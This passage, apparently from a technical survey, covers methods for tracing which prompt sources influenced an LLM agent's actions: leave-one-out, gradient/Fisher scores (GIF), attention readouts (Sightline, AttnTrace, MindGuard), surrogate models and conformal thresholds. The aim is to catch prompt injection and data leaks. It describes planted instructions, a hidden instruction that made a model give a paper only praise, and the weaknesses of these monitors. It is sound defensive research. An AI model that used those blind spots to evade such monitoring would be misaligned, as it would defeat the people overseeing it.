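The ordinary page isn't flagged, even though it made the recorded output e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely. The flag shows only which source had more influence than the user, so a tracker meant to identify which sources influenced an action should use the scores themselves.

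Many closed models don't provide these probabilities, so CausalArmor uses a *surrogate model*, an open model that processes the closed model's recorded prompt and output. The default is Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, which scores the full prompt and all the reduced ones in a single batch. Kim and colleagues tested different surrogates for an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro and found that CausalArmor stopped nearly all attacks when the surrogate had more than 12 billion parameters. This supports using surrogates to catch attacks, where the differences in score are large, but it doesn't show that a surrogate and the agent's own model would give the same score to a review that only slightly affected a choice.

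After flagging a text, CausalArmor has another model remove the instructions from it, hides the reasoning that the agent has written since reading it, and lets the agent choose its action again. On AgentDojo with Gemini 3 Pro, between 5% and 9% of attacks succeeded without a defence, depending on the type of attack, and at most 0.1% succeeded with CausalArmor. With the defence, the agent completed 87% of harmless tasks instead of 93% and took 22% longer. On DoomArena, a benchmark whose attacker follows the conversation and adapts to it, CausalArmor cut the share of successful attacks from 89% to 4%. These figures come from CausalArmor's own designers, and an audit of AttriGuard and CausalArmor, discussed below, adds to them.

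In one of CausalArmor's tests, Kim and colleagues removed the planted instructions but left the agent's reasoning in place, and the average attack success rate rose from 0.3% to 1.8%. In some cases the agent had already accepted the instruction in its own words and carried it out later. A tracker that tests a source's influence by removing the source but keeping text derived from it can therefore underestimate that influence.

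### Predicting the result of a rerun

When NeuroTaint's text comparisons find no match, its language-model judge receives the original history and a description of the same history with one source replaced by a placeholder. The judge then predicts whether the agent would still have called the same tool with the same arguments. If it predicts that the agent would not, NeuroTaint reports control influence. NeuroTaint repeats this for each source and reports the one with the highest confidence, or both if two sources seem to have caused the action together. In one example, Cai and colleagues describe querying the agent again, but in the prompt they print, they ask only for a prediction.

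A prediction is weaker evidence than a rerun, because a rerun records what the agent's model does without the source, while the judge can only estimate this from what seems plausible. A planted instruction to upload files looks like the cause of an upload, even if the agent had another reason. A mild review may look unimportant, even if it decided the choice between two similar suppliers. If two models had produced identical logs, the judge would have no basis for treating them differently, even though removing the source might change only one model's action. The confidence score doesn't help much, because it is the judge's own estimate and not a measured probability.

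NeuroTaint's high recall on control influence in TaintBench doesn't show how accurate these predictions are, because a judge can probably guess the intended flow from an obvious planted instruction. Comparing the judge's predictions with repeated reruns would be a better test, especially when the source contains no instruction.

The judge needs no access to the agent's model, and a query takes only 457 tokens on average. Where the agent's model is available, rerunning a single call also takes fairly little compute. It is safe because the tracker can read the proposed action without carrying it out. The judge could then help choose which sources to test first.

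## Measuring sensitivity with gradients

Leave-one-out needs a separate run for every source. A *gradient* gives a quicker estimate. It measures how fast the output would change if the input changed slightly, and a single backward pass through the network computes it for every token in the prompt. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) reports one example on a small Llama model in which the backward pass took 0.027 seconds and the forward pass took 0.069 seconds.

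A model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and computes everything else from these. Unlike words, embeddings can be adjusted by small amounts. Gradient methods estimate how the output would change if a source's embeddings moved a tiny distance, usually to a point that corresponds to no real word.

Geometric Information Flow (GIF) uses this idea to track labels. It estimates, in bits, how much a small change to a span's embeddings would change the model's next-token probabilities.

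### From a nudge to a number of bits

The calculation starts with the *Jacobian*, J, a table of the rates at which each number in the model's final internal state changes with each number in the source's embeddings. If an entry is 3, raising the embedding number by 0.01 raises the corresponding number in the internal state by about 0.03. A fixed matrix W converts the final state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities.

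The effect of a small change in the scores depends on how certain the model is. *Fisher information*, F, measures this sensitivity. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities p and 1 − p, the Fisher information about the difference between their scores is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and 0.0099 when p = 0.99, so the same small change has about 25 times as much effect when p = 0.5.

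Combining the slopes with the Fisher information gives one matrix for each source:

M = Jᵀ Wᵀ F W J

A small nudge u changes the next-token probabilities by about ½ uᵀMu, measured in KL divergence, which is a standard way to quantify how much two probability distributions differ. Liu and colleagues use the same matrix and explain why the formula is quadratic. The divergence is zero when there is no nudge and cannot be negative, so its slope there is zero, and the first term that can be nonzero is the quadratic one, which describes the curvature.

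GIF then treats the source as the input to a noisy channel. It imagines random noise of variance τ added to the source's embeddings, and defines the flow as the *mutual information* between the noise and the next token, which is the number of bits that seeing the token would reveal about the noise. An exact answer would require averaging the model's output over every possible value of the noise, so GIF uses an upper bound:

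flow ≤ ½ log det(I + τM) + o(τ)

Here I is the identity matrix, and o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ does. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of M, which measure how strongly the output responds to nudges in different directions, the main term is

½ [log(1 + τλ₁) + log(1 + τλ₂) + …]

For eigenvalues of 3, 1 and 0, with τ = 1 and base-2 logarithms, the score is ½ (2 + 1 + 0) = 1.5 bits. The direction with eigenvalue 0 adds nothing because nudges along it don't affect the output.

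In an example about hiring, GIF assigns 82 bits to injected text, 27 to the system prompt and 16 to neutral text. The order is informative, but the figures can't be literal amounts of information in one token. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most about 17 bits, and a yes-or-no hiring decision carries at most one. GIF's bound isn't subject to these limits because it describes a simplified channel whose output can be any set of numbers.

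### Estimating the score

Computing M exactly takes one backward pass for each number in the model's final internal state. That is 2,880 passes for GPT OSS 120B and 5,376 for Gemma 4 31B, so the exact calculation takes far more compute than running the model.

GIF therefore estimates only the sum of the eigenvalues, called the trace of M. Since log(1 + x) is never greater than x, half of τ times the trace is never less than the log-determinant score. In the example with eigenvalues of 3, 1 and 0, it gives 2.9 bits instead of 1.5. The estimate repeats four steps:

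1. Choose a random direction z in which to nudge the source's embeddings.
2. Compute how the scores for the next token would move.
3. Weight that movement by the Fisher information, which takes only simple arithmetic on the probabilities.
4. Carry the result back to the embeddings with a backward pass, and multiply it by z.

The average of zᵀMz over many random directions z equals the trace. GIF uses Hutch++, a refinement of this method that needs fewer repetitions. Under the guarantee GIF uses for Hutch++, about 181 repetitions give an estimate within 10% of the true value with 95% probability.

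Ranking the sources takes far fewer random directions than estimating their scores accurately enough to apply a threshold. GIF's own evaluation compared estimated and exact scores for 150 output tokens from AgentDojo tool calls. At the lowest setting for the number of random directions, the rank correlation between the two was 0.957. Raising the setting from 1 to 8 increased the correlation only to 0.986, but reduced the mean squared error from 30.5 to 0.17.

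### What the proof covers

GIF's designers checked their bound in Lean, a programming language for computer-verified proofs. The argument has three steps. The first replaces the average output under noise with the output for the original prompt, which can only raise the bound. The second shows that for small noise, the average divergence from that output is τ/2 times the trace. The third shows that the trace and the log-determinant give the same answer apart from a difference proportional to τ², which becomes negligible as τ shrinks.

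The proof assumes that the model responds almost linearly to small nudges, with an error that grows no faster than the square of the nudge's size. Lean also checks how the estimation error affects the final bound, but the accuracy of Hutch++ is an assumption.

The guarantee is *local*: it holds as the noise shrinks to zero around one particular prompt. It doesn't cover replacing a low rating with a high one, or deleting a page, because these changes are too large. It also doesn't give the size of the error at any particular noise level. And it applies to one output token with all the earlier text held fixed, so reasoning that the agent has already written can hide a source's influence, as it can when a tracker scores a recorded output.

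### Results on agent benchmarks

GIF was tested on the AgentDojo, MSB and AgentDAM benchmarks. AgentDojo and MSB contain planted instructions meant to make an agent misuse its tools. AgentDAM tests whether an agent reveals private information while working in a web browser. The agents ran on six open models: three sizes of Qwen3 (8, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Gemma 4 31B, and two sizes of GPT OSS (20 and 120 billion).

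These benchmarks record whether an attack or leak succeeded, but not which text influenced each action. The evaluation therefore ranked the prompt's tokens by their influence on each action and calculated the share of top-ranked tokens that came from the planted or private text. A run's score was the highest share for any of its actions.

They measured how well these scores separated runs with a violation from runs without one, using AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen run with a violation scores higher than one without, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The table gives averages over the six models, first for the top 5 tokens and then for the top 50:

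| Method | AgentDojo | MSB | AgentDAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIF | 75–91% | 84–92% | 64–75% |
| Gradient of the chosen token's score | 73–90% | 84–92% | 61–74% |
| RTBAS, based on attention | 56–84% | 53–76% | 54–57% |

GIF clearly outperformed RTBAS on average, though RTBAS did better on AgentDojo when Gemma 4 31B ran the agent and the ranking included 50 tokens. The plain gradient scored within three points of GIF throughout, so most of the benefit in these tests comes from using gradients, and Fisher information adds little.

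On a sample of runs, GIF's AUROC was about 11% higher in relative terms than when GPT-5.5 was asked to pick out the influential tokens. GIF cost $16 on average, compared with $148 for GPT-5.5.

In one run, a planted instruction told the agent to send the text of a specific email to an attacker's address. The agent sent something else to that address, and AgentDojo counted the attack as a failure. GIF attributed 31% of the information in the address to the planted instruction, so it found a real flow that the benchmark's label missed.

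GIF reportedly has near-perfect recall even without a second check. High recall is easy to achieve, since conservative merge misses no violations, so GIF was also tested on whether a judge model could use its output to reject false alarms. The judge received the user's task, the proposed action and the one to three spans with the most influence, and had to allow or deny the action. Across four judge models, detection scores were 0.97 to 1.22 times those of the same model reading the agent's whole log.

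The small model Qwen3 8B gained the most. When it read three spans, it matched GPT-5.5 reading the full logs on AgentDojo and MSB, at less than an eightieth of the cost. Selecting one span cut the tokens the judge processed by 63–73% on these two benchmarks, but by only about a fifth on AgentDAM, where the agents keep little history.

GIF needs access to a model's internals, so it would need a surrogate for closed models. Qwen3 0.6B was tested as a surrogate on AgentDojo logs from Qwen3 32B and from GPT OSS 120B, which is 200 times larger and belongs to another family. After the judge's review, F1 was within 0.7 percentage points of the score obtained with each agent's own model. This shows that a small surrogate can find the spans a judge needs, but the tests covered only planted instructions, as did those of CausalArmor's surrogates.

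### Confident outputs

The Fisher information of a two-token choice, p(1 − p), approaches zero as the model becomes certain. *Sightline*, by Xu and colleagues, shows that this is a general weakness. If p is the probability of the recorded token and J now stands for the slopes of all the token scores with respect to the source, then

‖gradient of log p‖ ≤ √2 (1 − p) ‖J‖

and the trace that GIF estimates is at most 2(1 − p) times the sum of the squared slopes, where p is the highest probability of any token. Both signals vanish as p approaches 1, unless the slopes grow fast enough to compensate.

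This is a problem because the signal can also vanish when the source is relevant. Xu and colleagues give a two-token counterexample that fits the purchasing agent's choice of supplier. Let u be 1 if the summary puts supplier K below the minimum rating and −1 if it puts K above. The agent must write "L" or "K", and the score of "L" exceeds that of "K" by βu, so a larger β makes the agent follow the summary more firmly. If p is the probability of "L", then at u = 1 the gradient of log p with respect to u is β(1 − p) and the Fisher influence is β²p(1 − p).

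| β | Probability of L at u = 1 | Gradient | Fisher influence | Probability of L at u = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.033 | 0.17 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00045 | 0.0045 | 0.00005 |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.00000004 | 0.0000008 | 0.000000002 |

In the last row, the gradient is about 4 in 100 million, yet changing the summary almost certainly switches the answer from L to K. Both signals weaken as the source more completely determines the answer. Leave-one-out avoids this problem here if the agent would be less sure of L without the summary.

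GIF's proof is still correct. Moving u from 1 to 0.9 at β = 20 leaves the agent just as certain of L, so small noise in the source conveys almost no information. But a taint tracker has to determine whether a different source would have led to a different action, and the local quantity isn't enough to determine that.

This limits what a low score can establish. In one of the GIF designers' examples, an agent rewrites private notes as a public comment that includes a neighbour's name but leaves out a home address. GIF gives the address a score of zero, which the designers treat as a certificate that no information flowed. The output supports them, since it doesn't contain the address. But if a budget note decided a confident yes-or-no answer and scored near zero, it would be wrong to conclude that no information flowed from the note.

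Confident outputs are common. For one in five of Qwen3-8B's outputs in the *Sightline* data, the model left less than 1% of the probability to other tokens, averaged over the first 32 tokens. Xu and colleagues divided the outputs of four small open models into fifths by confidence and measured AUROC in each, this time for telling inserted texts that reached the output from texts that did not. These are the results for the most confident fifth:

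| Method | AUROC across the four models |
|---|---|
| Attention reading (*Sightline*) | 90.9–96.0% |
| Leave-one-out | 84.2–88.9% |
| GIF, summed over 32 output tokens | 62.5–75.3% |
| GIF, next token only | 49.2–65.0% |

Summing over 32 tokens is Xu and colleagues' adaptation, and it improved GIF's results on every model. They also wrote the code for the competing methods, including GIF, which could put GIF at a disadvantage. However, the mathematics predicts the drop on confident outputs, and simple removal avoided most of it.

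### Why GIF can still catch attacks

The two sets of results differ mainly because the tests use GIF's scores in different ways. In its designers' tests, GIF ranks the tokens of one prompt by their influence on one output token. The Fisher information depends only on the output probabilities, so it is the same for every source in the ranking. Even if the model's certainty shrinks all the scores by a factor of a million, the planted instruction still ranks first. This also explains why the plain gradient did about as well as GIF. The plain gradient measures the slope of the chosen token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability), so it lacks the factor of 1 − p, but that factor hardly matters within a single ranking.

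Liu and colleagues provide separate evidence that such rankings are useful. They replaced the 5–20% of tokens that a method ranked highest with zeros and measured how much less likely the correct next token became. Their best gradient score beat the best established gradient method in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, though often by small margins.

Xu and colleagues compare scores between calls, as a taint tracker must when it applies one threshold to all of them. A source that determined a confident answer may score 0.0000008, while an irrelevant page in a call with an uncertain answer scores 0.05. Any threshold low enough to flag the source would also flag the irrelevant page. A ranking can't replace the threshold, because every prompt has a highest-ranked source, even if the model used none of its sources.

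High recall on attacks is also easier to achieve than correctly labelling every source of every action. A run contains many output tokens and often several actions, and GIF takes the highest score, so one clear signal is enough to flag the run.

In Xu and colleagues' own replay of AgentDojo runs, GIF had high recall but low precision. They set each method's threshold to miss about 5% of true flows, then blocked any tool call with side effects that still carried a label from injected text. GIF let through at most one of 34 attack calls on average, largely because it kept most of the labels. It removed no more than 15.7% of the label creep, compared with 50% for *Sightline*.

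This happens because detecting confident flows requires a lower threshold. When Xu and colleagues set GIF to miss 5% of true flows on ordinary calls to Qwen3-8B, it missed 27.4% of the true flows in the most confident fifth and none elsewhere. Even with those misses, it reported 88.9% of the unused texts as used.

### Repairing the signal

Part of the problem has a simple remedy. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, encountered the same factor while tracing a model's answers back to its training documents. They replaced log p with the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), because

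gradient of log p = (1 − p) × gradient of log-odds

In the two-token example, the log-odds of L are βu, so their gradient is 20 in the last row of the table instead of 0.00000004.

Yu and colleagues trained a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. In one test, a basic gradient method recovered 1% of the right documents. Switching to log-odds raised this to 35%, and also counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised it to 100%. Irrelevant tokens had diluted the signal, much as unrelated sentences dilute a page's embedding. These gains may not carry over to taint tracking, which deals with prompts rather than training sets.

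Liu and colleagues' version of the Fisher score also avoids most of the shrinkage. It keeps the direction in which the output probabilities are most sensitive and discards the eigenvalue, which contains the shrinking factor.

Neither change helps if the response goes flat earlier in the network. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x rises from 0 to 1 and then stays there. From x = 1 onwards, the gradient is zero, even though x caused the output to be 1. The same could happen with a rating of 3.0 inside the purchasing agent. If the network has already reduced the rating to "below the minimum", a small change to it alters nothing that follows, including the log-odds.

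Integrated Gradients, a method from the same 2017 paper, averages the gradient along a path from a neutral input to the real one, so it includes the stretch where the output was still changing. In language models, the path usually starts from embeddings of zero, which Liu and colleagues found distorts the result. Inputs near the start are unlike anything the model was trained on, and the gradients there are large and favour the earliest tokens regardless of meaning. The method also took about 20 times as much computation as a single gradient. Starting from a realistic alternative, such as a summary with a higher rating, avoids the meaningless inputs. However, the scores then add up to the effect of replacing the summary, which a tracker can measure directly with two runs.

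Repeated information weakens gradients in another way, even when the model is uncertain. A model's attention divides a fixed total weight among the tokens it reads. Suppose that two sentences state the same fact and each gets half the weight. Shifting a little attention from one to the other leaves the output unchanged. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* that the gradient for each sentence's share of attention then almost vanishes, although removing both sentences would change the answer. The gradient through the sentences' content remains, so a tracker loses only part of the signal. Their correction computes the backward pass as if the model had spread its attention more evenly, which approximates the effect of changing several sentences at once.

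## Reading attention and calibrating the miss rate

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network in which one operation, *attention*, moves information between tokens. Attention assigns a weight to every earlier token. A tracker can collect these weights in a single forward pass, without removing sources or computing gradients. Unlike gradients, the weights don't shrink when the model is confident. However, models attend to many texts that they don't use, so the weights need further processing before they can show whether a source reached the output.

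### How attention moves information

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for every token position and updates these lists in a series of layers. Most steps in a layer work on each position separately. Attention, the exception, runs in several parallel units called *heads*. Each head computes three shorter lists for every position: a query, a key and a value. To update position t, the head compares the query at t with the key of every position up to t and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

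a(t, i) = exp(q_t · k_i / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q_t · k_j / √d)

Here d is the length of a query. The head multiplies each position's value by its weight and adds the results to the numbers at position t.

The *reading mass* of a source S is the total weight that a head at output position t gives to the source's tokens:

m(t, S) = sum of a(t, i) over all tokens i in S

Suppose the purchasing agent is about to write the name of the supplier in its email, and one head has these weights:

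| Text in the prompt | Weights of its tokens | Reading mass |
|---|---|---|
| First token of the prompt | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Summary of the reviews | 0.22 on "3.0", 0.08 on the rest | 0.30 |
| Company rule | 0.15 on "3.5", 0.03 on the rest | 0.18 |
| Budget note | 0.02 in total | 0.02 |

Half of the weight falls on the first token, which is irrelevant to the choice of supplier. Many heads do this regardless of the prompt, a pattern known as an *attention sink*. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads, and others would produce different weights.

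### Four ways to score a source

The simplest score is the average attention weight over all heads and all of a source's tokens. Sinks and irrelevant heads make this average unreliable, and four methods are meant to improve on it.

In *RTBAS*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) multiply each attention weight by its gradient to estimate how much the output's probability depends on that weight. They give the sum, mean and quantiles of these estimates for each source to a small neural network, which predicts whether the output depended on that source. The network, trained on 40 labelled AgentDojo cases, was right 81% of the time on test data. Alternatively, they ask a second language model which texts the next action needs.

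Whichever screener it uses, RTBAS joins the labels of the selected texts and hides everything with a more restrictive label before the agent writes its final action. The attention screener needs a draft of the action to measure, so the agent has to write the action twice. As in the method of Siddiqui and colleagues, a wrong selection can spoil the task, but the label still covers everything the agent read when it wrote the final action. In 37 tasks involving private data, the attention screener identified exactly the right categories of data for 57% of tool calls, the same rate as assuming that every call used all the categories. The language-model screener was right for 70%.

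*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) is designed to find planted text in long prompts. It scores each text by averaging the attention on only the five tokens that receive the most, because a text that matters usually has a few tokens that receive a lot of attention. Wang, Geng and colleagues also found that attention spreads out when several texts call for the same output. If m tokens have identical keys, none of them can get more than 1/m of a head's weight. AttnTrace therefore repeats the measurement 30 times, each on a random 40% of the texts, and averages the scores. In one test with five false texts among the search results, 95% of the five highest-scoring texts were false ones, compared with 75% for plain averaging. However, AttnTrace always returns a fixed number of texts, so it would return five even for an answer that used none.

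In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) introduced AT2, which gives each attention head its own weight. They removed random parts of 2,000 prompts, 32 times each, and fitted the weights so that the weighted attention predicted the effects of removal. Training took about 64,000 forward passes, but scoring a new output then takes less than half the time of a single forward pass. AT2 predicted removal effects about as well as methods that run many removals on every prompt. Since it learns from removals, it also learns their errors, such as treating a source as unimportant when removing it changes nothing only because another source repeats it.

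*MindGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses attacks in which hidden instructions in one tool's description make the agent misuse a different tool, without ever running the poisoned one. It measures attention from the tool name and from the arguments of a tool call separately, which roughly separates control influence from content flow. It first removes attention sinks, which it recognises by their high total attention and its even spread across the output. It then adds up the squares of the remaining weights, so that many faint weights don't look like one strong one. A hundred weights of 0.001 add up to 0.1, the same as a single weight of 0.1, but the sum of their squares is only 1% as large.

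MindGuard raises an alarm when an unused tool's description has a high score relative to the combined score of the user's request and the called tool's description. With Qwen3-8B and an alarm threshold of 0.9, it caught 91% of poisoned calls and flagged 0.9% of normal ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attention is not strictly causal and that they cannot guarantee detection.

### What zero attention proves

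Xu and colleagues designed Sightline around a set of theorems about attention, all of which they checked in Lean. The central one limits how much a source can affect the output. Consider a head that combines a source's value v, with weight a, and another token's value w, with weight 1 − a:

result = a·v + (1 − a)·w

A small change to the source can alter this result in two ways. If it changes the source's value by dv, the result moves by a·dv. If it changes the source's key so that the query-key score rises by ds, the weight rises by a(1 − a)·ds and the result moves by a(1 − a)(v − w)·ds. Both effects contain the factor a, so both are zero when the head gives the source no attention.

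For a full-sized head, the theorem has the same form:

‖change at position t per unit of change at position s‖ ≤ a(t, s) × c(t, s)

The factor c depends on the model's weights and on its queries and values for this prompt. Information can also reach the output in several hops, for example from the summary to a later token in the prompt and from there to the email. Xu and colleagues apply the bound layer by layer, multiplying the attention weights and other factors along each route and then adding the products. If no route of non-zero attention leads from a source to an output position, small changes to the source cannot affect the output there.

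The theorem alone can rarely rule out a source, because attention weights are computed with an exponential, which is never exactly zero. The exceptions are models that limit some layers to a window of recent tokens, where tokens outside the window get a weight of zero. The theorem is more useful for deciding what a tracker should measure. In Qwen3-8B, the direct route from a source to the output accounted for a median of 71% of the effect of removing the source. Adding two-hop routes to Sightline's measurements didn't improve its accuracy.

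### Reading without use, and use without reading

A head can give a source nearly all of its attention without passing anything on. This happens if the model's weights turn the source's value into zero, or if another head writes the exact opposite and cancels it. Suppose that head A gives 0.6 of its attention to an unused web page and 0.4 to the summary. Head C gives all of its attention to the page and writes −0.6 times what head A would write for it:

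| | Web page | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Reading mass in head A | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Reading mass in head C | 1.0 | 0 |
| Contribution from head A | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Contribution from head C | −0.6 | 0 |
| Total contribution | 0 | 0.4 |

Both heads attend more to the page than to the summary, but only the summary affects the result. Any score that never falls as attention rises will rank the page at least as high as the summary, so no threshold can keep the summary and drop the page. A score that separates them has to count attention in head C as evidence that a source was not used.

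Low attention doesn't prove that a source went unused either. Suppose a register in the prompt lists supplier L as "active", and one head attends strongly to the register only if the supplier is "suspended". Let u be −1 for "active" and 1 for "suspended", and let the head's weight on the register be 1 / (1 + exp(−βu)), where a larger β makes the head more selective. With β = 20, the weight is about 0.000000002 for "active" and almost 1 for "suspended". If the agent would have written to someone else after reading "suspended", the outcome depended on the register, even though the head hardly attended to it. Fenton's program leaks its secret in a similar way, through an assignment that doesn't run.

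The theorem still holds in this example because it covers only small changes, and a tiny change to "active" would make almost no difference. A taint tracker also has to consider large changes. Xu and colleagues looked for hidden flows like this one among the 11,746 true flows in their data for Qwen3-8B and found none. Each source received a reading mass of 0.01 or more from at least 11 heads, and the median source did from over 1,000. Hidden flows may therefore be rare in ordinary prompts, but the theorem can't rule them out.

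### The learned readout

Sightline uses labelled examples to learn which heads' attention indicates use. It runs the model once on the recorded prompt and output and records three numbers per source for every head:

- the average reading mass over the output positions
- the highest reading mass at any output position, because a one-word decision may depend on a source at a single point
- the source's share of the head's attention to the prompt, leaving out the first token.

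With 36 layers of 32 heads, Qwen3-8B produces 3 × 36 × 32 = 3,456 numbers for each source. Sightline takes their logarithms, puts them on a common scale and combines them by logistic regression:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₄₅₆x₃₄₅₆

A source counts as used if z reaches a threshold. The weights can be negative, as the example with head C requires. In one recorded call, a user's query determined a short, confident answer and scored +5.7. A delimiter in the same prompt, which the model read but didn't use, scored −6.7.

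The method's accuracy depends partly on keeping the heads separate, since averaging them within each layer reduced Macro-F1 by 6.6 to 13.7 points. It also depends on letting the score fall as attention rises. Preventing this reduced AUROC on development data from 96.5% to about 92%, which is consistent with the cancellation example.

### Accuracy on unseen programs

Xu and colleagues trained the readout on one collection of Python programs and tested it on another. The test set had 2,842 model calls from 2,103 repository families, where a family is a code repository and its copies. It contained 4,918 inserted texts for each of four open models, and none of its repositories were in the training data. The table gives Macro-F1, on which conservative merge scores about 47:

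| Method | Gemma 4 E2B | Granite 4.2 3B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline | 86.7 | 84.1 | 81.1 | 86.0 |
| Replacement | 80.5 | 79.6 | 78.7 | 80.2 |
| Leave-one-out | 78.8 | 77.5 | 75.2 | 77.5 |
| ContextCite | 78.1 | 77.2 | 79.1 | 76.6 |
| RTBAS | 72.9 | 73.3 | 74.1 | 72.9 |
| AT2 | 75.9 | 71.3 | 75.3 | 71.6 |
| AttnTrace | 66.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 | 65.5 |
| GIF, summed over 32 tokens | 62.6 | 65.6 | 67.8 | 59.6 |

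"Replacement" swaps a source for a plausible alternative written by a language model and measures how much less likely the recorded output becomes. It was the best competitor on three of the models, ahead of every competing method that uses attention. Attention is therefore not a better signal in itself, and its usefulness depends heavily on how a tracker interprets it.

Sightline also had the advantage of learning directly from labels of use. To check how much this mattered, Xu and colleagues gave every competing method the same labels, along with the lengths of the texts and the number of sources in the prompt. All seven still scored 3.2 to 23.8 points below Sightline. A classifier trained on the model's internal states instead of its attention scored only 70 to 72.

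Sightline's lead over Replacement and ContextCite on Nemotron is too small to be statistically significant. Only 4 of Nemotron's 42 layers use attention. Another 21 keep a running state that they update token by token, which gives information a second way to move between positions. A source can also influence the output without being read, by making such a layer discard what it stored earlier. The theorem about attention covers neither effect.

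The 476 planted values that appeared word for word in the outputs provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's labels. Sightline reported all 476 flows. AttnTrace found 34–76% of them and RTBAS 42–77%, depending on the model.

### Choosing a threshold with a known miss rate

A high Macro-F1 doesn't show how many true flows a tracker will miss in use. *Conformal calibration* sets the threshold so that the expected miss rate stays below a chosen limit α. Sightline uses it as follows:

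1. Collect n groups of model calls with labels, such as n repository families.
2. From each group, pick one call at random that has a true flow, and then one of its true flows.
3. Compute the score of each chosen flow, which gives n scores.
4. Let k be the whole part of α(n + 1), and set the threshold at the k-th smallest score.
5. Keep the label of every source that scores at or above the threshold, and remove the rest.

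With 999 groups and a limit of 1%, k is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so the tenth-smallest score becomes the threshold.

If a new group comes from the same population as the other 999, and we pick one true flow from it in the same way, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores. Sightline misses the flow only if its score is below the threshold, which would put it among the ten lowest. The chance of a miss is therefore at most 10/1,000, or 1%.

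The number of groups limits what calibration can do:

| Groups | k for a 1% limit | Threshold | Highest expected miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | None, so every label stays | 0% |
| 99 | 1 | Lowest score | 1% |
| 150 | 1 | Lowest score | 0.66% |
| 999 | 10 | Tenth-lowest score | 1% |

A company that wants to calibrate for its own agents at 1% therefore needs labelled true flows from at least 99 separate groups. Using many flows from a few programs wouldn't work, because flows that share a prompt template tend to be missed together. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, describe the same problem with repeated measurements from each patient in a medical database. One of their solutions is to sample within groups, which Sightline adapts by choosing one flow from each group.

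The proof makes no assumption about how good the scores are. Even random scores would meet the limit, but they would remove hardly any labels. Calibration therefore lets researchers compare methods by how many spurious flows they remove at the same miss rate.

### Spurious flows removed at a 1% miss rate

Xu and colleagues repeatedly split the 2,103 families in half, calibrated each method on one half and tested it on the other. They also calibrated Sightline on a different collection of programs, to see whether a threshold set on one collection works on another.

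| Model | Sightline | Best other method | Sightline, calibrated on a different collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6% | 29.4% (RTBAS) | 56.2% |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 58.5% | 22.4% (AttnTrace) | 54.4% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 61.6% | 37.7% (AT2) | 60.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 43.9% | 26.8% (RTBAS) | 43.8% |

In each case, Sightline missed about 1% of the true flows, as intended. The different collection had only about 150 families, so each threshold came from the single lowest score, and the figures are averages over 500 random draws.

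A 1% miss rate matters more than it may seem to because most sources are used. Of 1,000 inserted texts, the model uses about 870 and does not use about 130. If Sightline removes 60% of the spurious labels and misses 1% of the true flows, it correctly removes about 78 labels and wrongly removes about 9, so roughly one in ten of the labels it removes belonged to a source that the model used.

The 1% is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the miss rate from a particular set can be higher. With 999 groups, there is about a 46% chance that the threshold's true miss rate exceeds 1%, though usually only slightly. A more cautious rule picks k so that this happens at most 10% of the time. With 999 groups, it uses the sixth-smallest score instead of the tenth. Under this rule, Sightline still removed 34–58% of the spurious flows.

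### Labels in an agent under attack

In the AgentDojo replay where GIF removed little label creep, Xu and colleagues examined 517 pairs of a source and a tool call, taken from 120 steps at which a Qwen3-8B agent called a tool. They used the readout trained on ordinary programs and calibrated it on other runs of the agent, with a 5% limit on the miss rate.

Sightline removed half of the label creep and missed 3.9% of the true flows. AttnTrace was next, with 38%. The policy that blocks untrusted labels at tool calls with side effects stopped all 34 calls that carried out an attack.

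Conservative merge would also have blocked all 34 attack calls, so the benefit is blocking them with half as many spurious labels. Because the experiment replayed recorded steps, it doesn't show how many more tasks an agent would complete. With only 34 attack calls, zero misses is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 8%. Sightline separated used from unused sources less well here than in ordinary programs, with an AUROC of 84.7% compared with 93–97%. Training the readout on agents' tool calls might narrow this gap.

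### Closed models and the cost per call

Providers of closed models don't reveal attention weights, so Sightline runs the recorded call through a surrogate model and measures its attention as if the surrogate had written the output. It also uses a readout and threshold specific to the surrogate.

To test this, Xu and colleagues had each of their four models read the other three models' calls. Compared with each model reading its own calls, macro-F1 changed by −4.2 to +3.2 points, and by −0.4 on average. Other researchers have used surrogates with commercial models. Zhong and colleagues found that attention in OPT-125m, a model with 125 million parameters, helped show which texts an agent's tool calls depended on. The signal was clearer for agents running on GPT-4o than on Claude. In AttnTrace's tests, Llama-3.1-8B found 92% of the planted passages that had misled GPT-5, about the same share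 as for its own outputs.

AttnTrace has also exposed a manipulated peer review. GPT-4o-mini reviewed a research paper that contained a hidden instruction to give only praise, and strongly recommended accepting it. AttnTrace split the 18,350-word paper into 100-word segments and, using Llama-3.1-8B as the surrogate, ranked the segment containing the instruction highest.

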